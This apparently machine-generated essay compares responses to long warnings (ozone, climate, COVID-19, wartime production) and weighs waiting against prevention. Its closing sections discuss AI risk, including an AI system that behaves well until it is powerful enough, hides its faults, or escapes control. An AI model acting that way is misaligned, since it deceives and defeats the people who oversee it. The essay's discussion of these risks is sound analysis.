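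When governments signed the treaty, the scientists behind the assessment agreed that CFCs were building up in the air, that chlorine destroys ozone and that continued growth would eventually cause serious losses. They did not agree on how large the losses would be, and could not yet explain the Antarctic hole. West Germany likewise cut sulfur emissions while researchers were still arguing about what was killing its forests. In both cases, governments needed scientists to agree that a danger existed, but acted before they agreed on its size.

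Karen Litfin thought Haas gave shared knowledge too much credit. The same scientific assessment could support either a freeze on CFCs or a deep cut. American officials who wanted a deep cut emphasized the measurable buildup of chlorine more than the disputed forecasts of ozone loss. In her view, the people who chose which findings to emphasize mattered as well as the experts.

### Thirty years of growing certainty

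In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC was certain that human emissions were adding greenhouse gases to the air and that this would warm the planet. It calculated that people would have to cut CO2 emissions by more than 60 percent immediately to keep the gas at its 1990 level in the air. It also expected that it would take at least another decade to detect human-caused warming unequivocally in temperature records.

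The IPCC's conclusions about human influence on the climate grew steadily firmer. In 1995 it reported a "discernible" influence. In 2001 it judged it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. In 2007 it judged it very likely that humans had, and in 2013 extremely likely, meaning a probability of at least 95 percent. In 2021 it called human influence "unequivocal". Between 1990 and 2021, annual CO2 emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than 60 percent. If scientific doubt had been the main obstacle to action, emissions should have slowed much sooner.

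The assessments did affect diplomacy. Governments signed the climate convention two years after the first report and the Kyoto Protocol two years after the second. Many countries and companies adopted net-zero targets after the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming. But consensus was not sufficient, because the IPCC could not make clean energy cheap or compensate coal miners, and it had no authority over governments that preferred to let others go first.

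### Does telling people about the consensus change their minds?

Some psychologists think consensus also works through public opinion. In the gateway belief model, proposed by Sander van der Linden and colleagues, people who learn that scientists agree become more likely to accept climate change, then to worry about it, and finally to support action. The experiment on competing messages showed that people do raise their estimates of scientific agreement when told about it, but the effects on acceptance, worry and support for action are much weaker.

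In 2024, Bojana Većkalov and colleagues published the broadest test so far, an experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries. Some participants read that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The researchers measured the effects in standard deviations (*d*).

| Outcome | Effect of the consensus message |
|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | *d* = 0.47 |
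| Belief that climate change is real and human-caused | *d* = 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Worry about climate change | *d* = 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero |
| Support for public action | No direct effect |

An effect of 0.47 means that the average person who read the message gave a higher estimate than about 68 percent of those who did not. With an effect of 0.10, the figure is 54 percent, and with no effect it would be 50. Also telling people that most scientists consider climate change a crisis made no further difference.

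Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern when they combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines. Messages about the scientific consensus had an average effect of 0.55 on people's estimates of how much scientists agree and 0.12 on their beliefs about the facts.

Hearing the same message for years might have more effect than reading one sentence in an online survey. In the 27-country study, the message also worked better on people who trusted climate scientists less, which suggests that it doesn't usually backfire. But an official consensus will probably have to persuade officials if it is to change policy quickly.

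### When the official view is wrong

On March 28, 2020, WHO announced on social media: "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." It said the virus spread mainly in droplets too heavy to hang in the air, and it mainly advised people to wash their hands, clean surfaces and keep at least one meter apart. If the virus could drift across a room, people also needed ventilation and better masks.

There was already reason to doubt WHO's claim. Sixty-one members of a choir in Washington State had rehearsed for two and a half hours on March 10. One had symptoms, and 52 of the others were later confirmed or probable cases. In July, 239 scientists supported an open letter by Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton asking health authorities to recognize airborne spread. Three days later WHO conceded that it could not rule out such spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. It described the risk more clearly in April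 2021, but did not use the word "airborne" for ordinary spread on its main public information page until that December, as Dyani Lewis recounted in *Nature* in 2022.

Part of the reason was an old error in medical textbooks, which taught that only particles smaller than 5 micrometers stay in the air. A team that included the aerosol scientist Linsey Marr traced this figure to research on tuberculosis, which has to reach the deepest part of the lungs to infect someone. Only particles that small get that far, but much larger ones can stay in the air. WHO's advisers on infection control came mostly from hospital medicine, and few specialized in how particles move through air. They also wanted strong proof before recommending respirators, which were scarce.

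Soumya Swaminathan, WHO's chief scientist at the time, later said that the organization should have acknowledged airborne spread much earlier. Nobody knows how many infections the delay caused. Governments did not have to wait for WHO. In March 2020, Japanese officials were already telling people to avoid closed spaces, crowds and close contact.

Consensus can also make a forecast too mild. In 2013, Keynyn Brysse and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama", because they fear looking alarmist and a group can most easily agree on a cautious statement. In 2007, the IPCC projected 18 to 59 centimeters of sea-level rise by the 2090s. It left out any future acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica because it did not think the research could support a number. By 2021, the IPCC's likely range for a high-emissions future reached about one meter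 by 2100, and it could not rule out a rise of almost two meters.

The bias toward understatement does not affect every forecast. In 1990 the IPCC's central projection was 0.3°C of warming per decade without new policies, and warming has been slower than that for most of the time since. But policymakers who want to know how bad things could get should be wary of a figure that everyone agreed to.

### The official assessments of AI

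Governments commissioned the first international assessment of AI safety at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, chairs it. His team finished the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) in six months, while the IPCC took almost two years to complete its first report. The first full edition followed in January 2025, and 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated its advisory panel (Bengio 2025, *International AI Safety Report*).

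More than 30 people wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which came out in February. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind commented on drafts, as did civil society groups and a panel nominated by governments, but the writers had the final say over the text. Governments can't delete anything from the report, and they don't have to endorse it. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second.

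The UN General Assembly has since established its own 40-member scientific panel on AI, in August 2025, and the members began three-year terms in February 2026, according to Minkara. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Members serve as individuals and need only agree broadly with what they publish. The panel is not allowed to consider military AI, although people could lose control if armies hand decisions to machines.

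The panel's first findings appeared on July 1, 2026, in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, and a full report is due in 2027 (United Nations 2026). At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News 2026).

Both groups conclude that AI is improving faster than people's ability to test or govern it, and that safeguards are inadequate. They also describe the same "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt rules that don't work, but those that wait for proof may get it too late. The UN panel adds that there is no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, several other experts worked on both assessments, and the panel cites the safety report repeatedly.

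The experts disagree most about where AI is heading. The 2026 safety report says its contributors differ on how quickly AI will improve and how severe the risks will become. Some researchers find it plausible that losing control of AI would lead to human extinction, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the problem in time.

Any such assessment also goes out of date quickly. The UN panel cites evidence that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that pace, the length would grow three to eight times between one annual report and the next. Over a five-year IPCC cycle, it would grow almost 400 times even at the slower rate.

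To keep up with AI progress, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) published two updates to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, one on capabilities in October 2025 and one on safeguards that November. Even so, the 2026 edition, published in February, used evidence from before December 2025, when AI could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer half an hour. A year later, leading models often finish tasks that take a day or more. The two descriptions assume different levels of reliability, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap. The 2026 edition's reassurance that AI could not yet work on its own long enough to escape control therefore needs checking again.

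### Climate science in 1990 and AI today

In 1990, climate scientists disagreed about how much warming a doubling of CO2 would cause. The IPCC's report that year still used the Charney report's range, and even the low end, 1.5°C, meant noticeable warming. The scientists were relying on physics that was almost a century old, and the climate's basic behavior would not change while they studied it.

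AI researchers have no comparable theory, and their opinions range from no danger to extinction. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023. Depending on the question's wording, 38 to 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median answer to most versions was 5 percent. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award for the methods behind modern AI, but Bengio and Hinton warn of catastrophe while LeCun dismisses the idea. AI developers also keep much of the best evidence private, whereas climate scientists could take their own measurements.

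By this comparison, AI experts are further from a consensus about the main danger than climate scientists were in 1990. They are closer to agreement on some narrower points, such as how fast AI is improving and how little anyone can guarantee about its behavior. The ozone negotiators began with a similarly narrow agreement. They too lacked a reliable forecast of the damage, but they could measure the chlorine, and they wrote a treaty that scheduled reviews of the evidence.

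## Can a late but fast response make up for lost time?

A late response can make up for lost time if the danger grows slowly enough. Optimists think this often happens, because people who ignore a distant threat act very fast once it becomes concrete. There are impressive historical examples, but in each of them people had done much of the work before the emergency, sometimes for other reasons. In early 2020 many governments changed course within weeks, which was fast for governments but too slow for a virus whose cases doubled every three days.

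### Fast responses and the work behind them

In May 1940, as German troops advanced through France, President Franklin Roosevelt called for the capacity to build 50,000 aircraft a year. American factories built about 2,000 military aircraft in 1939, about 6,000 in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944. Military spending rose from less than 2 percent of the economy to almost 38 percent, and carmakers stopped making civilian cars in early 1942.

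The factories had a head start. Boeing's B-17 bomber had first flown in 1935, and since 1938 Britain and France had been placing orders that paid for American companies to enlarge their aircraft plants. About one American worker in seven was unemployed in 1940, so employers could hire quickly. Large warships took longer to build. Before Roosevelt's speech, the navy had already ordered all three carriers with which it won the Battle of Midway in June 1942.

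Diplomats can also respond quickly to a disaster. The Chernobyl nuclear reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, and five months later governments adopted two conventions. One requires countries to report accidents that could spread radiation abroad, and the other sets out how they help each other afterward. By comparison, Europe had taken 18 years to agree on binding cuts in the pollution behind acid rain. But the nuclear negotiators had earlier work to build on. The International Atomic Energy Agency had existed since 1957 and had members from both Cold War blocs. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, its experts had written voluntary guidelines on both subjects, which the negotiators turned into treaties.

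The conventions also dealt with what to do after an accident, which was the easier part of the problem. Governments did not adopt a binding treaty on reactor safety until 1994. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, which had the same severity rating as Chernobyl, they agreed only on a voluntary action plan.

Europe's break with Russian gas was larger and much more expensive. Russia supplied about 45 percent of the European Union's gas imports in 2021 and about 15 percent in 2023. Germany had no terminal for importing liquefied natural gas by ship when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but it opened one that December. Households and factories also cut their gas use by almost a fifth.

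Russia had interrupted gas supplies in 2006 and 2009, and some countries had used that warning to connect their gas networks and adapt pipelines to run in either direction. Lithuania and Poland had also built import terminals. Germany instead backed a second pair of pipelines from Russia. There was still gas to buy because American companies had built export terminals for commercial reasons. But the price in Europe briefly rose to more than ten times its usual level, and EU governments set aside roughly €650 billion to protect consumers. Pakistan and Bangladesh could not afford to compete for the same shipments and suffered blackouts.

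The COVID-19 vaccines are the best example for those who think a late but fast response can make up for lost time. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and on December 2 British regulators authorized the first vaccine backed by a large trial. *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* (Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues, 2026) notes that this usually takes a decade or more, and puts the cost of developing the vaccines and delivering them for a year at $79.4 billion. More than half of that went to advance orders, which let companies build up production before they knew whether their vaccines worked. The total excludes all pre-pandemic research, including the years of work on coronavirus spikes and mRNA.

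### How many lives did the vaccines save?

Estimates of how many deaths COVID-19 vaccines prevented differ by a factor of almost eight. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, fitted an epidemic model to deaths in 185 countries and territories, excluding China, and then simulated the same epidemics without vaccines. They estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in the first year based on official death counts, or 19.8 million based on excess deaths. Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2025), in *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination*, estimated about 2.5 million over almost four years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 4.0 million.

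Ioannidis's team divided the world's population by age and other characteristics. For each group, they multiplied the deaths they would have expected without vaccines by the share that vaccination prevents. This leaves out people who escaped infection because those around them had been vaccinated. *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* shows that such a count is a minimum as long as vaccinating some people does not harm others. But the omission explains little of the gap between the two estimates, because 15.5 million of the deaths prevented in Watson's larger estimate, or 79 percent, came from direct protection.

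Most of the disagreement is therefore about how many people would have caught the virus and how many of them it would have killed. In EATG's *New study shows millions saved by COVID vaccination*, Ioannidis says the early studies overestimated the vaccines' effectiveness, gave too little weight to how it fades, and relied on less credible fatality rates. He has argued since 2020 for lower fatality rates than most epidemiologists accept.

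Watson's team also assumed that people and governments would have behaved the same way without vaccines. But many people would have stayed home as deaths mounted, and longer lockdowns would have saved some of the 19.8 million, though the lockdowns would have done great harm. The number of lives that vaccines saved is probably between the two figures.

Even saving 1.4 million lives would be a great achievement for a late response. But by official counts, about 1.5 million people had already died when the first patient outside a trial received a dose on December 8, 2020. The vaccines also reached poor countries late. A year after that first dose, 69 percent of people in high-income countries had completed a course of vaccination, compared with less than 4 percent in low-income countries.

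### The lost weeks of early 2020

WHO learned of an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on December 31, 2019. On January 20 Chinese officials confirmed that it spread between people, and three days later they closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million. *The Lancet* then published an account of the first 41 hospital patients, six of whom had died. WHO declared an international emergency on January 30. Governments therefore knew by the end of January that the virus was contagious and could kill, but they did not know how often it killed or how many people spread it without symptoms.

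South Korea approved a company's test for the virus on February 4, using the emergency powers it had adopted after MERS. In the United States, the test kits the government sent to state laboratories were faulty. Until February 29, regulators required hospitals and private laboratories to get approval before using their own tests.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's second report, published in November 2025, calls February 2020 "a lost month", according to Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). Prime Minister Boris Johnson chaired none of that month's emergency meetings, and government work slowed during a school holiday. *Domesticating models* recounts that on March 3 the government's scientific advisers discussed a statement that the virus was very likely already spreading in the UK. The government first asked people with symptoms to isolate, then asked everyone on March 16 to avoid unnecessary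 contact.

The advisers, relying mostly on early data from China, believed that cases were doubling every five to six days. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, compared confirmed cases across Europe and found that they had doubled about every three days before governments intervened. Increased testing could have exaggerated the growth in cases, so the team also checked Italian hospital and intensive care admissions, which had grown at least as fast. They presented the result to government modelers on March 20, along with a second analysis that agreed. The government closed pubs and restaurants that day and announced a lockdown on March 23. By then about 114,000 people were catching the virus each day, according to *Estimating number of cases and spread of coronavirus disease (COVID-19)*.

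The Inquiry concluded that locking down a week earlier would have prevented 23,000 deaths in England by July 1, or 48 percent of first-wave deaths, according to BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*. The number matches a model in Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions*. In that model, locking down a week earlier reduces the death toll from 48,600 to 25,600 (range 15,900 to 38,400), and locking down a week later raises it to 132,800.

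*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* uses a different model and estimates the deaths avoided at 34,000. It also suggests that locking down one week earlier could have shortened the lockdown from 69 days to 35. The Inquiry thought Britain might have avoided a lockdown altogether if voluntary measures had begun before March 16.

These figures cover only the first wave. The Inquiry does not claim that Britain's total of 227,000 deaths would have been lower, and Knock's team warns that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn restrictions had also come sooner. Politicians were not solely to blame, since the Inquiry found that government scientists had underestimated the virus's speed and had at first advised against early restrictions. But the government was late again in the autumn, when everyone knew what the virus could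 do. The Inquiry called its delay of a second lockdown until November "inexcusable".

### What a delay costs

If cases double every *d* days, waiting *t* days multiplies them by 2^(*t*/*d*). A week's delay multiplies cases by about five (2^(7/3)) if they double every three days, but only by about 2.2 if they double every six days, as some of the British advisers assumed. The table compares both increases with the warming that the world's current CO2 emissions cause over the same period.

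| Delay | Cases, doubling every 3 days | Cases, doubling every 6 days | Extra warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 5 times as many | 2.2 times | 0.0004°C |
| 2 weeks | 25 times | 5 times | 0.0007°C |
| 4 weeks | 645 times | 25 times | 0.0015°C |

A government also can't tell right away whether its measures are working. Infected people take days to fall ill and more days to reach a hospital. Pellis and colleagues found that the effect of a new restriction takes at least nine days to appear. If confirmed cases double every three days, they can grow eightfold in that time, and doubling the number of hospital beds gains only three days.

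In Knock's model, each week of delay multiplies deaths by about two or three, which is less than the table implies. The fivefold figure describes unchecked growth, and many people were already avoiding contact by mid-March. The virus also kept spreading in care homes after the lockdown began. Once restrictions are strict enough, however, cases shrink by a steady proportion. In mid-April, every 100 infected people in England passed the virus to about 68 others.

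Warming builds up differently, because it depends on the total amount of CO2 people have emitted. UNEP estimates that every five years of emissions at the current level add about 0.1°C to peak warming, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*. A simple calculation gives about the same figure. People emit about 43.3 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, or 217 billion in five years. The IPCC's best estimate is that each 1,000 billion tonnes warms the planet by 0.45°C, so five years of emissions cause about 0.1°C of warming. The IPCC's likely range for warming per tonne gives 0.06 to 0.14°C.

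A few months' delay therefore matters far less for the climate than for an epidemic, but nothing in the climate system brings the total back down quickly. To reverse 0.1°C of warming, people would have to remove about five years' worth of current CO2 emissions from the air and store them permanently, according to IIASA's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*.

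Delay also makes it harder to stay within any given limit on total emissions. Suppose the world emits 40 billion tonnes a year and can emit 800 billion more before it reaches the limit. If it starts now and cuts emissions by the same amount each year, it has 40 years to reach zero, because average emissions over that time are half the starting level. If it keeps emitting at the current rate for five years first, it uses up 200 billion tonnes and then has only 30 years to reach zero. Each year of delay shortens the time available for the cuts by two years.

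### When late action works

Late action has worked best when people could see what was causing the harm. The source of the radiation over Sweden was clear once the Soviet Union admitted the Chernobyl accident, and it was clear that Russia had cut off Europe's gas. In March 2020, by contrast, officials were seeing COVID-19 infections from more than a week earlier, so the outbreak always seemed smaller than it was.

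People also need a remedy they know how to produce. Engineers had built bombers and gas terminals before, and scientists had already worked on coronavirus vaccines. Money and urgency help much less when the science is missing. In April 1984, shortly after researchers identified the virus that causes AIDS, the US health secretary hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Researchers were still looking for an effective one four decades later.

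Even a known remedy requires spare capacity. The United States had idle workers in 1940, and Europe could outbid poorer countries for gas in 2022. But in March 2020 almost every country wanted masks at once, and no government could overcome the worldwide shortage within weeks by spending more.

Finally, a late response needs enough time to take effect. The United States had almost 19 months between Roosevelt's call for aircraft and the attack on Pearl Harbor, with an ocean on either side and Britain still fighting. France began a large rearmament program in 1936 and was building several hundred aircraft a month by the spring of 1940, but Germany defeated it in six weeks. Britain took over France's orders for American planes.

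## When is it safe to wait for harm and then adapt?

Waiting is safe if people will notice the harm early, can trace its cause and can still undo most of it. It can also make sense when a danger is improbable or prevention is very expensive. Much of modern safety came from reactive adaptation, which means waiting for harm to appear and then repairing, adjusting and regulating. For example, engineers made cars and aircraft safer by studying crashes. So a society that does not act on a forecast has not necessarily wasted its warning.

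### The case for learning from mistakes

The best-known defense of reactive adaptation is *Searching for Safety* (1988), by the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. According to *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book, Wildavsky contrasted "trial and error" with "trial without error". Planners who want trial without error have to guess which dangers are real. If they guess wrong, they spend money on a threat that never arrives and have less left for real ones. They also lose what people would have learned from small mistakes. Wildavsky preferred resilience, the ability to recover from harm and come back stronger, because wealth and knowledge are useful against almost any danger. Britain's pandemic plans support this argument, since officials prepared for influenza and then faced a coronavirus.

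Wildavsky thought resilience was usually better, but not always. Ten years earlier, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had written in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if a society were so fragile that the slightest error could spread and cause catastrophe, it would need to anticipate the difficulties it could not recover from.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a similar argument about AI. Their version of resilience, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, includes advance work such as early warning systems, accident reporting and stronger computer security. They prefer it to nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can have powerful AI. They argue that governments would struggle to enforce such limits because the technical knowledge is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. If a limit failed,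 society would have few other defenses. An email filter doesn't depend on these limits, because it can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) uses the early internet as its main precedent. Self-spreading programs called worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites. Software companies responded by fixing their products, paying outsiders to report flaws and using automated tools to find more. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. This worked because no attack destroyed the internet or the companies learning to defend it.

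Waiting can fail even when everyone survives the harm, because people may not be able to identify the harm or its cause. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, people can usually tell when a faulty car caused a crash, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. But researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does, and regulators have been slow to act. The harm from leaded gasoline was even harder to identify, because nobody could see the damage it did to a particular child.

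### How reliable must a late response be?

Suppose prevention costs 2 and removes a danger completely. Without it, there is a 10 percent chance of a harm that costs 15 if people catch it in time and 100 if they don't. If *q* is the chance of catching it in time, the average cost of waiting is:

0.1 × [15*q* + 100(1 − *q*)] = 10 − 8.5*q*

Waiting has a lower average loss than prevention only if 10 − 8.5*q* is less than 2, which means *q* must be greater than 8/8.5, or about 94 percent. A society that would catch the harm nine times out of ten should still choose prevention, because its average loss would be 2.35 from waiting and 2 from prevention.

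More generally, suppose prevention costs *C* and the harm has probability *p*. If the harm occurs, it costs *L* if caught and *D* if missed, and *q* is the probability of catching it. Waiting has a lower expected cost than prevention when *q* is greater than (*D* − *C*/*p*) / (*D* − *L*). The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Chance of catching the harm above which waiting wins |
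|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| The harm has a 5% probability | 71% |
| The harm has a 2% probability | 0% |
| The harm has a 20% probability | Waiting never wins |
| Prevention costs 5 | 59% |
| A missed harm costs 30 | 67% |
| A missed harm costs 1,000 | 99.5% |

Waiting works well when the harm is improbable, prevention is expensive, or a missed harm does limited damage. If the probability of harm is 20 percent, prevention is cheaper even for a society that is certain to catch the harm, because repairs alone would cost 3 on average.

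Resilience makes waiting more attractive. If it reduces the cost of a harm caught in time from 15 to 5, and people catch the harm 95 percent of the time, waiting costs about 1 on average. A government could then spend almost 1 on resilience and still do better than prevention. But a 94 percent chance of responding in time is a demanding standard. Britain locked down too late twice in 2020, and the fastest emergency responses of the past century relied on years of earlier work.

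### Waiting for evidence

The calculation assumes that people must either act now or wait for the harm, but sometimes they can wait for evidence instead. If researchers were certain to learn whether the danger was real in time to prevent any damage, society would have to pay for prevention only 10 percent of the time. The average cost would be 0.2, a tenth of the cost of acting at once. Astronomers were in this position with the asteroid 2024 YR4, which they ruled out as a threat years before it could have hit.

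Societies can pause a risky activity while they wait for evidence. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry studied irreversible decisions. They showed that if people will know more later, keeping both choices open is worth more than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits implies.

OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that its owner can preserve or clear for farming. If the forest turns out to contain something valuable, such as useful genetic information, preserving it for good is worth 320. If not, preserving it for good is worth only 60. Preserving it for now and clearing it later is worth 140, and clearing it at once is worth 200. If the two outcomes are equally likely, committing to preserve the forest forever is worth 190 on average, so clearing it at once looks better.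 But an owner who waits to find out what the forest contains can keep it if it is valuable and clear it if not, which is worth 230 on average.

When a harm is irreversible, uncertainty can be a reason to hold off the activity that might cause it. In the 1980s, American politicians instead used uncertainty as a reason to let power plants keep emitting sulfur. But *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that a delay can cause people to miss an opportunity, and that it helps only if they expect to make a better decision later or expect the action to become more worthwhile. The value of keeping the option open may also be small. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered considerably less than more ordinary questions, such as how to value the forest's benefits to other countries.

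### When prevention is irreversible too

A company that scraps a coal plant cannot recover its money if warming turns out milder than expected. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, examines the conflict between cutting emissions more today to avoid permanent damage and investing less in pollution controls to avoid wasting money. In an earlier model, Kolstad had found that faster learning favors lower emissions now if the money spent on controls can be recovered. If it cannot, uncertainty could favor either course.

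Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, modeled a government choosing when to pay an unrecoverable cost to end emissions. The damage from each unit of pollution changes unpredictably over time. Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, the government should act when this damage reaches a certain level. In the model, it should wait until the damage reaches γ/(γ − 1) times that level, where γ is above 1 and falls as uncertainty grows. With a discount rate of 4 percent, no trend in the damage and a volatility of 20 percent a year, γ is 2, so the government should wait until the damage is twice the level set by the ordinary test. But the model assumes that damage rises smoothly with pollution, so it does not cover a sudden catastrophe.

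Prevention can also mean giving up benefits. If prevention in the first example required society to give up benefits worth 6, its full cost would be 8, and waiting would be the better choice even if the chance of catching the harm were only 24 percent. People who expect AI to cure major diseases can therefore reasonably accept weaker safeguards than people who expect little from it, even if both groups agree about the danger.

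### Does precaution forbid everything?

A rule that favors prevention is usually called the precautionary principle. In 1992, governments adopted a mild version in the Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In 1998, a group of scientists, officials and activists issued the stronger Wingspread statement, which requires anyone who proposes a risky activity to prove it safe.

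Sunstein (2003) objects in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that a strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all". Every course of action, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a rule against risk forbids them all. A country that rejects nuclear power, for example, may burn more coal.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* replies that Sunstein's objection works only if any risk, however small, triggers the rule, and if acting is about as risky as not acting. Most versions of the rule apply only to serious threats, and one choice is often much riskier than the other, as with leaded gasoline. The objection is convincing against the strongest version but not against the milder ones. Sunstein himself supports precautions against worst cases that could be catastrophic in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006).

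The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has tried to specify when extreme caution is reasonable. The rule known as maximin tells people to choose the option with the least bad worst case. It often gives poor advice, since it prefers an option that pays 7 or 6 to one that pays 15 or 5. Gardiner would use it only when four conditions hold:

- nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably;
- people care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees;
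- the other options could have unacceptable outcomes;
- the threat is realistic.

### What people can adapt to in a warmer world

Climate change causes some harms that people can adapt to and others that they can't reverse. In August 2003, a heat wave killed about 15,000 people in France. The government then introduced heat warnings and plans for protecting elderly people. When another heat wave struck in July 2006, about 4,400 fewer people died than researchers would have expected from past experience. Cities can also build sea walls and farmers can switch crops, though rich countries can do so more easily.

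People cannot rebuild an ice sheet after it melts. The IPCC has concluded, from limited evidence, that if warming stays between 2 and 3°C, the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets will almost completely disappear over several thousand years. Melting Greenland's ice alone would raise sea level by about seven meters. The IPCC also estimates that 3 to 14 percent of the land species it assessed will probably face a very high risk of extinction at 1.5°C of warming.

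These losses are permanent in different ways. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, separates the loss of flexibility from the loss of something distinctive. Money can replace a flooded warehouse but not an extinct species. Irreversible harm is not always catastrophic for people. For example, if the sea rises over many centuries, cities have time to move. Governments can therefore delay some local defenses, but if they wait for an ice sheet to collapse before cutting emissions, they will be too late to save it.

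### A catastrophe that ends the capacity to respond

Reactive adaptation requires survivors who can still change course. If a catastrophe kills everyone or permanently takes away people's control over their future, nobody can adapt afterward. In the worked example, if a missed harm costs 10,000, the chance of catching it must exceed 99.95 percent for waiting to be the better choice. The probability that the harm happens at all also matters. If it were only 1 in 10,000, waiting would cost at most 1 on average, and prevention that costs 2 would not be worth it. Treating extinction as infinitely bad makes its probability irrelevant, because any chance of it, however small, would justify any expense.

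Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI belongs in this category. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developer's or user's intentions with disastrous results, by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They expect organizations to give AI important decisions only after it has proved reliable on lesser ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it real power. An AI system might behave well only until it had enough power, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on by examining the system's internal workings and using other AI to help detect it.

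Yudkowsky and Soares think AI does belong in this category. They argue that testing a system too weak to overpower people can't show how a system strong enough to do it will behave. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that even survivable mistakes could come too fast for people to learn from each one. If the past century's events had happened ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, they may not stay that way.

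The main disagreement is about whether weaker systems' failures are a good guide to those of stronger ones. If they are, a slow takeoff would give developers many chances to learn from failures that do little harm, and waiting could be fairly safe. But if a capable system can hide its faults until nobody can stop it, a longer takeoff might only produce more false reassurance.

A risk being speculative is not enough to justify waiting. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if research might show it to be zero, as happened with the asteroid 2024 YR4. But Arrow and Fisher's argument also applies to this kind of uncertainty, and it favors delaying irreversible steps until the research is done. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject numerical estimates of AI risk because there are no similar past events or precise models to base them on. Their objection undermines calculations like the one above,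 but it also implies that Gardiner's condition is met, since nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably. Their case for waiting therefore depends on how realistic a catastrophe is and what would have to be given up to prevent it.

Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI would do a great deal of harm. Restrictions could concentrate power in a few companies, deprive defenders of useful tools and permanently expand governments' control over what people may build and publish. But the expansion of government control may not be permanent. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that the United States once restricted encryption software and later lifted the restrictions, after court rulings and government decisions. By contrast, once a company publishes the files that let people run an AI model themselves, it cannot recall the copies.

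The two sides can agree on some preparation. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect, and *Radical Optionality* recommends policies that keep options open while the risks remain uncertain. But governments have to build the ability to change course before they need it. In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor called the US government's work on resilience so far "underwhelming". They suspect that restricting a few AI companies looks more attractive because the president can do it alone, while resilience requires Congress to fund it and many agencies to work together. Meanwhile, many schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended against cyberattacks.

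## Are climate change and COVID-19 a fair sample of long warnings?

Climate change and COVID-19 are probably not a fair sample of long warnings. On a longer list of eight well-known warnings, societies used about three and partly used the others, which is a better record than those two cases suggest. But nobody chose the eight at random either, and they are too few to show whether societies act in time in a quarter of cases or in half.

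### Sleepwalk bias

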